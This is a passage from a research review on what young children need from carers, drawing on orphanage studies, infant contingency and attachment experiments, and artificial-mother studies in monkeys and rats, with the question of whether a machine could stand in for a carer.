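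Hawk and colleagues also excluded 200 of the 485 eligible children from the analysis, including 98 with only one assessment. The evidence that training alone helped depends on how the researchers analysed the data. Their first evaluation, in 2008, found few differences between the training-only home and the home with no intervention. A benefit appeared when Hawk and colleagues analysed babies who had come straight from hospital separately from children who had first lived with a family. The full programme showed a benefit in both analyses, so that is the safer finding.

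The later follow-ups had less dramatic results. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Importance of Loving Care within Children's Institutions* (2016) describes research on 135 children from the three homes who went to live with Russian families. According to *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families*, the children had left the homes at very different levels of development, but their new parents' ratings of them differed less than the researchers had expected. Children from the most improved home were less aggressive and less indiscriminately friendly towards strangers.

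Family life may have made up for much of what the other two homes had lacked, or parents' questionnaires may not have been sensitive enough to detect the remaining differences. Hawk and colleagues report that the home kept the programme going for at least six years without outside money.

### Growth on the same food

Children can grow poorly because of how people treat them. Groark, Groza and colleagues (2012), in *The Development and Care of Institutionally Reared Children*, call this psychosocial growth failure. They cite the St. Petersburg project as evidence that better relationships can improve growth without any change in nutrition.

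A later project in Kazakhstan tried similar changes. *Case report* (McCall, Groark and colleagues, 2022) describes how local staff in two institutions set up wards with six or seven children of mixed ages and two primary carers, without changing the food or medical care. Before the project, 165 children there were about one standard deviation below the international average in height and weight, which put them behind roughly 84 per cent of children raised in families. They generally stayed at that level as they got older.

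Only 11 children spent at least four months of their first two years in the fully changed wards. Of the six who entered before their first birthday, four gained 1.5 to 2 standard deviations in height and about one in weight. Of the five who entered later, two made clear gains, two stopped declining and one showed no consistent improvement.

These are large changes in very few children. Two of the six youngest had started to catch up before they entered the new wards, as extremely small children in these institutions usually did. Nobody measured how the carers behaved, and it isn't clear how staff chose the children. The results fit those from St. Petersburg but would not persuade many people on their own.

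Even in St. Petersburg, where the menu stayed the same, children may not have eaten the same amount before and after the changes. Carers had previously fed babies in silence, in as little as four and a half minutes. A carer who notices that a baby has paused but is still hungry will probably get her to drink more from the same bottle. Better care might also reduce stress and help her absorb the milk. Undernutrition may therefore be one way unresponsive care does harm, as well as an alternative explanation for the harm.

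### How long deprivation lasted

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children adopted from Romania by English families, most of them from globally depriving orphanages, and compared them with 52 children adopted within the UK before the age of six months. Michael Rutter, the psychiatrist who led the study, argued that a child's health had little influence on how long the child stayed in an orphanage, because most had entered in the first weeks of life and few could leave until the Romanian regime fell in December 1989. Adoptive parents could still choose between children, but this was much less of a problem than in an ordinary adoption study.

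Children who left before about six months went on to have few more problems than the comparison group. After that point, the risk of lasting, multiple problems rose sharply, but it did not keep rising with longer stays. Even so, Gunnar and Reid report that one-fifth of the children who left after six months had no problems in any area studied, from childhood to young adulthood.

Groark, Groza and colleagues compare this with children from the psychosocially depriving Russian homes, for whom the rise came at around 18 months. The harm therefore seems to depend on how severe the deprivation is as well as how long it lasts. Hunger and illness may have sped up the harm in Romania, but the Romanian orphanages also had far fewer carers per child, which could be the reason instead.

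In 2008, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues tested the role of food more directly by looking separately at Romanian adoptees who had not been seriously underweight when they arrived in Britain. At age 11, those who had spent more than six months in institutions still tended to have smaller heads, lower IQs and more mental health problems than the comparison group. This is good evidence that the harm did not require obvious undernutrition, but children of normal weight could still have lacked a specific nutrient, such as iron or iodine. Groark, Groza and colleagues note that iron deficiency can persist after adoption, because a child who is growing fast needs extra iron to make new blood.

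### Affectionate women and scheduled stimulation

Two much smaller interventions provide evidence on whether children need a person or just more stimulation. In the 1930s, the psychologist Harold Skeels arranged for 13 children under three to move from an Iowa orphanage to an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The older girls and women who lived there played with and fussed over them, and nearly every child ended up with one adult who took a special interest in them. The children's average IQ rose from about 64 to 92. The average for 12 children who stayed in the orphanage fell from about 87 to 61.

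Skeels traced both groups as adults and published the results in 1966. All 13 of the children who had moved were living independently, while four of the other 12 were still in institutions.

The women had time and affection but no professional training, and most of them would have scored badly on an IQ test themselves. But Skeels put the comparison group together afterwards, IQ tests are unreliable at such young ages, and families adopted 11 of the 13 children who had moved, which probably explains a good deal of their success as adults. The children also had more toys and outings in their new home, so the results, though striking, don't separate the effect of affection from that of stimulation.

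A Korean trial tested something closer to what a machine could provide. In 2003, Kim, Shin and White-Traut reported on 58 newborns in an orphanage who were randomly assigned to ordinary care or to ordinary care with extra stimulation. The extra stimulation was a woman's voice, massage and eye contact for 15 minutes, twice a day, five days a week, for four weeks, which is only ten hours in total. The babies who received it grew more in weight, length and head size, and were ill less often. They were still ahead in growth at six months.

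A robot could keep to that timetable, play a recorded voice and perhaps massage a baby safely. But in the trial a person gave the stimulation, and someone looking into a baby's eyes will find it hard not to respond when the baby reacts. The control group had no extra visits, so the trial can't show whether the babies benefited from the sensations or from the company. A third group receiving the same programme from a machine would have helped to answer that. The researchers measured growth and illness but not attachment or language, which a missing relationship would be expected to affect most.

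### How far each rival explanation survives

Undernutrition explains some of the harm, especially in the Romanian orphanages, but not all of it. Children fell behind even in homes with adequate food, and better care improved their development without a change in diet.

Prenatal harm was common among these children. *Characteristics of children, caregivers, and orphanages for young children in St. Petersburg* (St. Petersburg–USA Orphanage Research Team, 2005) reports more poor perinatal circumstances (problems around the time of birth) than one would expect. In Hawk and colleagues' analysis, such problems mostly predicted how low a child started, not how fast the child then developed. In the home with no intervention, children who had previously lived with a family maintained their level of development while the others declined, even though their mothers were more likely to have used alcohol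 or drugs in pregnancy. McCall adds that researchers have not found a consistent link between perinatal problems and adopted children's later difficulties at school or with behaviour, though the records are often poor. Prenatal harm therefore explains the children's low starting point better than it explains what happened to them afterwards.

Selection remains a serious problem for studies that simply compare children in institutions with children in families. It cannot easily explain the Bucharest results, because researchers chose the children for foster care by lot. Experiments that raise animals without mothers also avoid the problem. Selection could still account for some of the differences between homes in St. Petersburg.

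Lack of stimulation is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Responsive adults also stimulate children by talking to them, carrying them about and handing them toys, so every successful programme here increased both response and stimulation. The best evidence that stimulation is not enough comes from work by Tizard and Rees from 1975, cited by Gunnar and Reid, on unusually good institutions with small family-like groups, plenty of staff and a stimulating environment. Children there could still have social and emotional difficulties, which Gunnar and Reid think were probably due to the lack of stable attachment figures. If they are right, a machine that kept a child busy and interested might protect some of the child's cognitive development but still leave much of the social harm.

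## Which features of a caregiving relationship do young children depend on?

A good carer responds quickly, understands the child's signals, comes back every day, gets up at night and expects to stay for years. The successful programmes in Bucharest and St. Petersburg improved several of these features at once, so they can't show which ones the children needed. Other researchers have tried to vary one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same.

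To show that young children need a feature of caregiving, researchers must show that children do badly without it even when they have everything else. This is much harder than showing that children do better with more of it. Researchers cannot ethically withhold a feature from a child for long, so most experiments last minutes, and the longer studies rely on care arrangements that already existed.

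### Contingency

Babies notice quickly when someone stops responding to them. The standard demonstration is the still-face procedure, which the psychologist Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978. Li, Woudstra and colleagues ran it in the homes of four-month-olds (*The Effect of the Still-Face Paradigm on Infant Behavior*, 2019). Each baby sat in an infant seat facing a parent, who played normally for two minutes without toys. At a signal, the parent stopped and looked at the baby with a neutral face for one minute, without speaking, touching or reacting. The parent then played normally again for a minute.

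During the still face, babies usually smile less, look at the parent less and fuss more. Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg (2009), in *The Many Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm*, reviewed more than 80 studies and found this effect in boys and girls, in high-risk and low-risk families, and with longer and shorter episodes. The babies' mood did not fully recover when the parent started playing again. These are averages, and when Li and colleagues tested 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese babies, only a minority showed the whole expected sequence. Smiling and looking fell in both countries, but distress followed a different pattern in the Chinese babies.

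The procedure also cannot isolate the effect of contingency, because it removes the parent's expression, voice and touch along with the responses. A frozen face may be alarming in itself.

In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen published a subtler test. A mother and baby sat in separate rooms and interacted live over closed-circuit television. The baby then saw a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier. She smiled and talked just as warmly, but she was no longer responding to what the baby was doing. The babies, who were 6 to 12 weeks old, smiled less and looked at her less during the replay.

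Braarud and Stormark (2008) explain in *Sosiale ferdigheter hos små spedbarn* that other researchers had mixed success in repeating this. Hains and Muir (1996) found the same drop in five-month-olds, but also in a control group who saw their mothers live throughout, so the babies may just have been tired. Rochat and colleagues (1998) gave every phase a fixed length and found that babies of two to four months did not distinguish live from replayed mothers. Nadel and colleagues (1999) replicated the original result, and the babies in their study became interested again when the live mother returned.

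In Braarud and Stormark's laboratory in Bergen, researchers alternated three live phases with two replay phases. Thirteen babies aged two to four months preferred looking at their mothers in every live phase but in neither replay phase. Because this preference returned after each replay, tiredness can't easily explain its absence during the replays.

In the second replay phase in Bergen, the babies saw their mothers live while the mothers watched old footage of the babies. The babies again lost their preference for looking at their mothers, even though the mothers were trying to respond.

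In a second Bergen study, with 45 babies, only the half who fussed less preferred a live mother. Braarud and Stormark argue that Hains and Muir's babies were too old for the test and that Rochat and colleagues did not wait for mother and baby to begin a real exchange. Both points are reasonable, but critics could fairly object that the effect appears only under conditions its supporters choose. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, conclude that babies respond to a replay much as they do to a still face by four months, and earlier in some studies. That seems about right, though Hains and Muir's result does not fit it easily.

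These experiments show that babies notice and dislike it when responses stop depending on what they do, but they don't show that a long-term lack of contingent responses harms them. An experiment described by Terrace and colleagues comes closer to showing an effect on development. Nine-month-olds heard their mothers speak either right after they babbled or at times unrelated to their babbling. Only the babies who got prompt responses began to use the sound patterns in their mothers' speech.

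Babies can notice responses that don't come from a person. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) sat 30 babies aged five to six months in front of a plush monkey that moved its head and repeated the sounds they made. The mother and experimenter stayed out of sight. Over three minutes the babies vocalised more and more often, which suggests that they had learned the connection between their sounds and the monkey's responses.

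When the experimenter switched the monkey off, the researchers expected the babies to make a burst of sounds, as if trying to restart it. There was a possible burst, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded another 24 babies because they fussed or cried too much. No group saw a monkey that made noises at random, so some of the increase may have come from babies getting used to the toy.

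Responding to a baby more often is not always better. Parents ordinarily respond to only about 30 to 50 per cent of a baby's sounds, according to Diprossimo and colleagues. In a 1998 experiment, Ann Bigelow found that babies of four and five months were most responsive to strangers who responded about as often as their own mothers did, and less responsive to those who responded either more or less often.

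Mcquaid (2007), in *Relationship Between Maternal Contingent Responsiveness and Infant Social Expectations*, counted how often each of 61 mothers returned her baby's smile within one second. When the mothers held a still, unresponsive face, babies whose smiles were returned more often made more attempts to regain their mothers' attention. This held after Mcquaid accounted for how much both mother and baby smiled. Babies therefore seem to learn from a particular person how much response to expect. It is not known what they would learn from a toy that answers every sound.

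Contingency also gives children some control over events. Pollak and Gunnar (2025), in *What Developmental Science Has to Say about Caregiving*, give the example of a toy monkey that claps cymbals. One-year-olds smile and laugh if they start it themselves, but often cry if it starts suddenly on its own.

### Sensitivity

Mary Ainsworth, who developed the idea of sensitivity, thought it was the main reason some children become securely attached and others do not. Researchers have tested this many times and found a real but modest connection.

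*Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024) combined results from nearly 23,000 pairs of carers and children. The correlation between a carer's sensitivity and a child's attachment security was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.26 for mothers and 0.21 for fathers, a difference that could be due to chance.

A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sensitivity account for about 6 per cent of the variation in security. If half of all carers were classed as sensitive and half of all children as secure, roughly five in eight children of sensitive carers would be secure, compared with three in eight of the others. A difference of that size would be worth having across a population, but it would not reliably predict how any one child will turn out.

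Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Research Review*, pooled earlier meta-analyses and compared several outcomes:

| Outcome | Correlation with sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Attachment security | 0.25 |
| Language | 0.26 |
| Cognition | 0.23 |
| Social and emotional problems | −0.07 |

Sensitivity was about as closely related to children's language and thinking as to the bond it was supposed to explain, and it was hardly related to their social and emotional problems.

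The true correlation between caregiver sensitivity and attachment may be stronger than 0.25. Researchers often rate sensitivity from a few minutes of play, and the correlation was higher in studies with longer observations or more reliable raters. Researchers also disagree about what to rate. Nivison and colleagues cite a count of more than 50 instruments intended to measure sensitivity, only eight of which contained the key elements of Ainsworth's original scale.

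Most of these studies also looked at ordinary families, where even a carer with a low score usually talks to the baby and picks her up when she cries. A modest correlation among such carers is weak evidence of what would happen with no sensitive care at all. Similarly, height might have little to do with diet in a town where everyone eats enough.

Institutions provide a more extreme comparison. In *Children in Institutional Care*, van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues combined six studies and found that 17 per cent of children in institutions had a secure attachment to their favourite carer, compared with 62 per cent of children in typical families. They also describe the Metera Babies Centre in Athens, which provided adequate food and health care. Carers there were less sensitive than mothers even when looking after only one child, so workload did not fully explain their behaviour. Besides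 receiving less sensitive care, the centre's children spent 17.5 hours a day in bed and saw many different carers.

However, part of the correlation may exist because easy babies get better responses, the same problem as with the Bucharest ratings of carers. Training experiments deal with this problem better. In *Less Is More* (2003), Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues pooled results from programmes designed to improve parenting. In the randomised studies, parents' sensitivity rose by about a third of a standard deviation and children's attachment security by about a fifth of one. This is good evidence that sensitivity helps, although the programmes may also have changed other things about the parents.

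It is also unclear whether sensitivity matters more than other qualities of care. In a 1997 meta-analysis, De Wolff and van IJzendoorn found that related qualities, such as warmth, emotional support and stimulation, predicted secure attachment about as well as sensitivity did. Children may be able to become secure through several combinations of these qualities, with no single one being essential.

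### Continuity and selective bonds

Tizard and Rees described well-staffed, stimulating London nurseries where children lived full time. Barbara and Jack Tizard and their colleagues studied these nurseries in the 1960s and 1970s. Staff changed often, and the nurseries discouraged them from becoming close to any one child, because the child would suffer when that staff member left.

Tizard's team followed 65 children who had entered residential nurseries before they were four months old. By the age of two, each child had been looked after by an average of 24 carers who stayed for at least a week. For those still there at four and a half, the average was about 50.

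At two, the nursery children were slightly behind in language, but those still in the nurseries at four and a half had average IQs. Children in Spitz's foundling home and the Bucharest institutions did much worse. This suggests that a well-staffed, stimulating institution can protect a child's intellectual development without giving the child a lasting bond.

Tizard and Judith Rees reported in 1975 that only eight of the 26 children still in nurseries at four and a half had a clear attachment to a member of staff. Another eight were withdrawn and unresponsive, and the other ten were friendly and attention-seeking with almost anyone, including strangers. Staff said that most of the children did not care deeply about anybody.

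By then, other children from the nurseries had moved to adoptive parents or back to their biological mothers. Jill Hodges and Tizard traced many of them at 16 and published the results in 1989. Most of the adopted teenagers were close to their parents, so a child could still form a strong bond after two or more years without one. Those who had returned to their biological families were less often close to their parents, some of whom had been ambivalent about having them back. Both groups had more difficulty with people their own age than comparison teenagers did, and were less likely to have a special friend.

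Lionetti (2015) cites a later meta-analysis with similar findings. Attachment partly recovers when children move from institutions to adoptive or foster families, but children adopted after their first birthday more often have insecure or disorganised attachment.

The researchers did not randomly assign children to stay in the London nurseries or leave, and the numbers were small. The nurseries also combined high staff turnover with a policy of emotional distance. Allowing staff to be affectionate might have improved the results even with the same turnover, while making staff permanent might not have helped if they remained distant.

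An institution where carers stay would make a useful comparison. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues describe SOS Children's Villages where one carer lives around the clock with six to eight children. If these children do much better socially than the London children did, continuity and closeness together are probably responsible, but separating their effects would still be difficult.

Continuity is also different from predictability. Pollak and Gunnar report that predictable care is associated with better development even after controlling for sensitivity and positive regard. They define predictability to include regular meals and bedtimes, but also whether a frightened child can count on someone for comfort. A machine could keep perfect bedtimes for years without ensuring that the same person comes when the child is frightened. The clearest evidence on whether the same person will come is from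 what happened to babies at night.

### Availability at night

On many kibbutzim, collective communities in Israel, babies used to sleep in a communal infants' house. They spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents, who put them to bed there and went home. At night, women from the kibbutz took turns monitoring the children, often over an intercom. A baby who woke and cried might wait a while before someone she hardly knew came. Other kibbutzim had switched to having babies sleep at home but kept the same kind of daytime care.

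Abraham Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (1994). They tested babies with their mothers in the Strange Situation, the separation test the Bucharest team also used.

| Where the babies slept | Mother–baby pairs | Securely attached |
|---|---|---|
| In the infants' house | 23 | 48% |
| At home | 25 | 80% |

The groups were similar in the babies' temperament, the quality of their day care, recent events in the family and how mothers played with their babies. The comparison is therefore unusually clean for attachment research, because the main known difference was who came to the babies at night.

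In a 1997 study, Sagi and colleagues looked at mothers' accounts of their own early relationships, which usually predict a baby's attachment fairly well. The accounts matched the babies' attachment in 76 per cent of pairs when the babies slept at home, but in only 40 per cent when they slept communally. Sleeping communally seems to have weakened the influence that mothers had on their babies during the day.

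The study was small, with only 48 pairs, and each kibbutz had chosen its own sleeping arrangements, so families who slept together may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured. It also can't show that babies need their mothers in particular at night, since a single familiar night nurse who came promptly might have done just as well. Almost half of the communal sleepers were securely attached, so having a parent there at night was not necessary for a secure bond, at least for babies who saw a responsive parent every day.

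### Commitment

A foster carer can be warm and responsive while thinking of the arrangement as temporary. The psychologist Mary Dozier wanted to know whether this affects the child. Her team developed an interview called This Is My Baby, which asks foster carers questions such as whether they would like to raise the child and how much they would miss the child. Raters score the answers for commitment.

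Dozier and Oliver Lindhiem (2006) measured commitment in 84 foster carers. Those who had already fostered many children tended to be less committed to the current one, and carers were more committed to children who had arrived at a younger age. Placements were more likely to last when carers were more committed. In a smaller study, John Ackerman and Dozier (2005) found that children whose foster mothers had been more emotionally invested in them early on had a more positive view of themselves at age five and gave better answers about how to cope with separations.

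The researchers could not assign children to committed carers, and carers and children influence each other. In 2007, Lindhiem and Dozier found that carers were less committed to children with more behaviour problems. A difficult child could therefore weaken a carer's commitment, lose the placement and develop more problems, even if commitment did little for the child directly.

Commitment probably matters mostly because of what it leads to. A carer who expects to keep a child has more reason to get up at night, put up with a bad month and learn what the child's moods mean. Commitment also makes continuity more likely. Pollak and Gunnar note that when foster children have to move, careful preparation reduces both disruption to their behaviour and physical signs of stress. So some of the harm from a broken placement may come from how it ends.

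### Live speakers, recordings and video calls

Young babies can hear the differences between speech sounds in every language, but they gradually lose this ability for languages they do not hear. In a study published in 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested whether recordings could preserve it. As Terrace and colleagues describe, nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes had 12 laboratory sessions in Mandarin. Those who played with live Mandarin speakers could still distinguish Mandarin sounds afterwards, but those who saw or heard recordings of the same speakers did no better than babies who had heard no Mandarin.

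This was strong evidence that hearing the right sounds is not enough at that age. But unlike a recording, a live person is physically there, can hand the baby a toy, and responds. In a similar study with live Spanish speakers, babies who engaged more with the speakers socially learned the sounds better. That suggests interaction matters, although an attentive baby might simply learn more from anyone.

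In *Skype Me!* (2014), Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested whether young children can learn words from an adult who responds to them but is not in the room. They studied 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. An adult taught new verbs to some of the children in person and to others over a live video call, while the rest watched a recording of a video call with a different child. The recording showed the same sort of friendly adult on the same sort of screen as the live call, but her pauses and answers did not fit what the watching children did. Children learned the verbs in person and over the live call, but not from the recording.

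This experiment is the clearest evidence in this area that contingency matters for learning, because the live and recorded calls were otherwise so similar. It also shows that the adult did not need to be in the room. But each group had only about a dozen children, they were much older than Kuhl's babies, and the lesson lasted minutes. The adult on the live call was also a person who could notice when a child was confused, so the experiment tested more than quick replies.

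A later experiment suggests that babies can learn something from recordings. Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl (2018) let nine-month-olds tap a touchscreen to start clips of a Mandarin speaker. Babies who did this with another baby showed stronger signs of learning in their brain activity than babies who did it alone. The recorded speaker could not respond to either group. Live teaching by an adult may therefore be the most reliable way for a baby to learn speech sounds, though not the only one.

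### Touch

Touch is hard to study on its own because people who hold a baby usually also look at her and talk to her. In a variation on the still-face experiment, Dale Stack and Darwin Muir asked mothers to keep an expressionless face but continue touching their babies. The babies smiled more and fussed less than in the usual version without touch, so touch can partly make up for an expressionless face.

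The strongest results concern survival. In 2021, the World Health Organization published a trial with 3,211 low-birthweight babies in Ghana, India, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. Among babies who had skin-to-skin contact with their mothers or another carer from soon after birth, 12 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 15.7 per cent of those who had it only after they were stable. The trial supports early skin-to-skin contact, but it does not show that touch itself prevented the deaths, because the contact also kept the babies warm, helped with breastfeeding and kept mothers beside them around the clock. The most direct attempts to separate touch from feeding used infant monkeys and artificial mothers.

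### Necessary or merely helpful?

| Feature | What the main studies measured | Evidence that it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency | Smiling, looking and distress during a still face or replay; babbling; verbs learned from live and recorded calls | Moderate for some early learning. Weak for long-term wellbeing, because the experiments were so short |
| Sensitivity | Correlation with attachment security; effects of training parents | Weak for any particular level, though there is good evidence that it helps. Studies of ordinary families can't show what happens without it |
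| Continuity and selective bonds | IQ, attachment and friendships among children from the London nurseries | Moderate for social development. Evidence against for IQ, which was average without them |
| Predictability | Children's development, with sensitivity statistically controlled | Weak, because the evidence in children is mostly correlational |
| A familiar carer at night | Attachment security on two kinds of kibbutz | Weak. It seems to help considerably, but 48% of babies were secure without it |
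| Commitment | Interviews with foster carers; how long placements lasted; children's views of themselves | Weak, because children's behaviour also affects commitment |
| Live interaction for language | Babies' ability to distinguish foreign speech sounds; toddlers' learning of new verbs | Moderate for a responsive partner. Evidence against for physical presence in toddlers, who also learned over video calls |
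| Touch | Babies' mood during a still face; survival of low-birthweight babies | Weak for touch alone, because skin-to-skin care also provides warmth, feeding and closer attention |

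## What happened when animals were raised by artificial mothers?

Nobody may raise a child by machine as an experiment, but researchers have raised monkeys, rats and quail that way. They decide what the infant's carer is made of, whether it moves and whether it reacts.

### Wire and cloth

In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant rhesus monkeys by bottle at the University of Wisconsin. They were heavier and healthier than infants raised by their mothers. They also clung to the cloth nappies on their cage floors and had tantrums when staff took these away for washing. Harlow doubted the usual theory of the time, that infants come to love their mothers because mothers feed them.

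*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes eight newborn monkeys that each lived with two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood padded with sponge rubber and covered in terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both were heated. The cloth mother supplied milk to four of the infants, and the wire mother supplied it to the other four.

Infant monkeys spent far more time on the cloth mother than on the wire mother throughout 165 days of testing, whichever one fed them. Those fed by the wire mother went to her less as they grew older, although the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them predicts that they would go to her more.

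Harlow raised other infants with only one artificial mother, either cloth or wire. The two groups drank the same amount and gained the same weight, though the wire group had softer stools, which Harlow took as a possible sign of stress. He called the wire mother "biologically adequate but psychologically inept", which fairly describes care that meets physical needs without providing a relationship.

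The cloth mother also worked as a secure base. Harlow put four of the infants in a strange room full of objects for three minutes at a time, twice a week for eight weeks. With the cloth mother there, they clung to her at first and later made short trips to explore, returning to her in between. When she was absent, they crouched, rocked and screamed, and their distress scores were about twice as high. The wire mother's presence made no difference.

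Softness alone was not enough to calm the infant monkeys. There was always a cloth nappy in the room, but clutching it never calmed them. Four infants raised without any artificial mother were no calmer when the cloth mother was present, so the monkeys apparently had to be familiar with it before it could calm them.

The bond also lasted after Harlow separated four infants from their artificial mothers at about five and a half months. Over the next six months of tests, they still opened a window to look at the cloth mother more often than at the wire one. When he covered the cloth mother with a clear plastic box, they soon settled down and explored around it, so seeing the mother comforted them somewhat even when they could not touch it.

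These infants showed several of the signs of attachment that Petters and colleagues list, including preference, a shared history and use of a secure base. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) concluded that the infant's relationship with its artificial mother was "a full one".

### What the cloth mother did not provide

As the monkeys that Harlow's team raised with cloth mothers grew up, many rocked and clutched themselves, and they were bad at playing, mating and getting on with other monkeys. Some of the females who later had young ignored or attacked them. By the early 1960s it was clear that the cloth mother was not the "very superior monkey mother" Harlow had joked that his team had engineered.

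An infant's devotion to a carer is therefore poor evidence that the carer is good enough. Harlow's attempts to build a rejecting mother also show this. *Rigorous Experiments on Monkey Love* (Suomi, van der Horst and van der Veer, 2008) describes one that shook the infant off, another that threw it off with a small catapult and a third that pushed out spikes. The infants came back every time the device returned to normal.

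These monkeys were deprived of playmates as well as mothers. To prevent disease, the laboratory housed them in separate cages, where they could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. When Harlow and his wife Margaret, also a psychologist, later let some cloth-raised infants play with others for about 20 minutes a day, those infants developed much more normally. The lack of playmates probably caused a good deal of the social damage.

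Time with peers did not fully make up for the lack of a mother. Bastian (2003) compared the social rank of monkeys raised by their mothers, monkeys raised only with peers, and monkeys raised with an artificial mother and limited time with peers. At age three, the monkeys with artificial mothers ranked below the other two groups, which did not differ. By adulthood, the mother-raised monkeys outranked both other groups, and the monkeys with artificial mothers still tended to rank lowest. Limited time with peers and the lack of an adult each seem to have lowered the rank of the monkeys with artificial mothers.

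Complete isolation did the most harm. According to the University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*, Harlow and his colleagues concluded that monkeys could recover only if they had been motherless for less than 90 days, and estimated the human equivalent at six months. That limit was too pessimistic. In 1972, Harlow and Stephen Suomi reported that monkeys isolated for their first six months recovered much of their social behaviour after living with younger, normally raised monkeys, which clung to them and then drew them into play.

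### Mothers that moved, and dogs

William Mason, a postdoctoral researcher in Harlow's laboratory, helped plan the first artificial mothers. Suomi and colleagues recount that Mason wanted a clean test of food against touch, so he left the project when Harlow insisted on giving the mothers heads and faces. He later tested another feature, movement.

Mason and Gershon Berkson published the main experiment in 1975. They raised infant monkeys with cloth mothers that were alike except that some stood still and others were motorized and moved around the cage on an irregular schedule. Most of the infants with stationary mothers developed habitual rocking, one of the most common abnormalities in monkeys raised alone, but the infants with moving mothers did not.

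The moving mother went up, down and sideways whatever the infant was doing, so the benefit did not depend on a response to the infant's behavior. The benefit may have come from the motion itself, which is part of being carried by a real mother, or from having to chase and hold on to something unpredictable.

The improvement was also limited. Infants with moving mothers sucked their own fingers and toes as much as those with stationary mothers. In *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on social responsiveness*, Anderson, Mc Kenney and Mason (1977) studied adolescent monkeys, four or five years old, that had spent their first year with moving or stationary mothers. At first, the males raised with moving mothers generally avoided social contact, even though moving mothers had cured their rocking in infancy.

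Mason then tried dogs as substitute mothers, which can play, leave, return and resist rough handling. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, compared monkeys raised with dogs and monkeys raised with inanimate substitutes. Both groups lived in outdoor cages with plenty to look at. When shown coloured slides at 18 to 30 months old, the dog-raised monkeys looked more often and for longer, and reacted much more to novel and complex pictures.

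In *Cognitive style*, Capitanio and Mason (2000) gave dog-raised and surrogate-raised monkeys problems to solve in four experiments over five years. The two groups did about equally well on most measures, but only the dog-raised monkeys used consistent strategies. The same monkeys had already differed in how well they managed complex social interactions. These results are a little like those from the London nurseries, where children had average IQs but often lacked close relationships.

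Unlike a dummy, a dog is warm, has a smell, moves by its own choice and reacts. These studies cannot show which of these differences helped.

### Does it help if the mother responds?

The surrogate most like a modern companion robot was tested at the California National Primate Research Center in 2010. *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors* (Brunelli, Blake and Willits, 2014) describes a woolly cylinder with two arms and a feeding bottle on top. The surrogate produced a vibrating heartbeat when an infant pressed a button on the surrogate's chest, and played a recording of a friendly call made by monkey mothers when the infant squeezed its dummy teat.

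Six infants had this version, and six had a nearly identical one that did not respond and was less free to move. From about five weeks old, every infant also lived with another infant. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups.

That is weak evidence against the importance of responsiveness. The infants were in pairs, so each group had only three pairs to compare. Wires came loose and batteries ran down, so the responsive mother did not always respond. A heartbeat and one recorded call are also much less than a real mother, or even a talking toy, provides.

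The researchers then treated the 12 infants as one group and compared them with 10 raised in pairs without an artificial mother. Observers recorded which behaviours occurred in successive 15-second intervals.

| Behaviour | With an artificial mother | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clinging between cage partners | 5.6% of intervals | 11.1% |
| Friendly behaviour towards the partner | 10.6% | 18.5% |
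| Touching or mouthing things in the cage, not counting the artificial mother | 29.0% | 21.9% |
| Foraging | 11.4% | 3.4% |

The reduced clinging is a benefit, because pairs of infants raised together often hold on to each other so much that neither explores. The drop in friendly behaviour is harder to interpret. The infants may have directed some of it at the artificial mother, a woolly cylinder, rather than at each other, which would be a form of displacement. The comparison group also came from the previous year and had shorter observation sessions, so the differences may not all be due to the device.

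Other experiments suggest that responses do matter. Brunelli and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux, in which some infant monkeys could work levers to get food and treats, while others received the same things at the same times without any control. The monkeys with control were less fearful and explored more. No carer was involved, so a machine can supply this benefit.

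Dettmer, Kaburu and colleagues (2016), in *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys*, randomly assigned some newborn monkeys to extra time face to face with a human, who looked into their eyes and smacked her lips at them, as monkey mothers do. Other newborns got extra handling instead. At two months, the face-to-face group showed more interest in other monkeys. The benefit came from something beyond touch, though the study does not show whether a mechanical face would have worked as well.

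### Stroked rats and chicks with robots

Researchers can control an infant's care more tightly in rats. Alison Fleming's team in Toronto took pups from the nest a few days after birth and raised each one alone in a plastic cup floating in warm water, while a pump delivered milk through a tube. A mother rat's licking makes her pups urinate, among other things, so the researchers stroked the pups with a damp brush instead. Some pups got only two sessions a day, each lasting less than a minute. Others also got several longer sessions in which their whole body was stroked.

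Andrea Gonzalez, Fleming and colleagues reported in 2001 that females raised with minimal stroking later licked and crouched over their own pups less than mother-raised females did. Extra stroking reduced the difference. In 2004, Vedran Lovic and Fleming found a similar pattern for attention. Artificially raised females were worse at switching to a new rule when the old one stopped working, and extra stroking reduced this problem too.

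A few minutes of brushing a day therefore replaced some of what a mother does, and a machine could presumably do the brushing. But the pups had also lost their littermates, whom the brushing did not replace.

The type of stimulation mattered too. In the 1980s, Saul Schanberg and colleagues at Duke University found that levels of growth hormone fell in rat pups separated from their mothers. Stroking the pups with a wet brush restored the levels, but moving their limbs or rocking them did not, although movement prevented a different abnormality in young monkeys. There is no reason to expect one feature of maternal care to replace a mother in every species and for every outcome.

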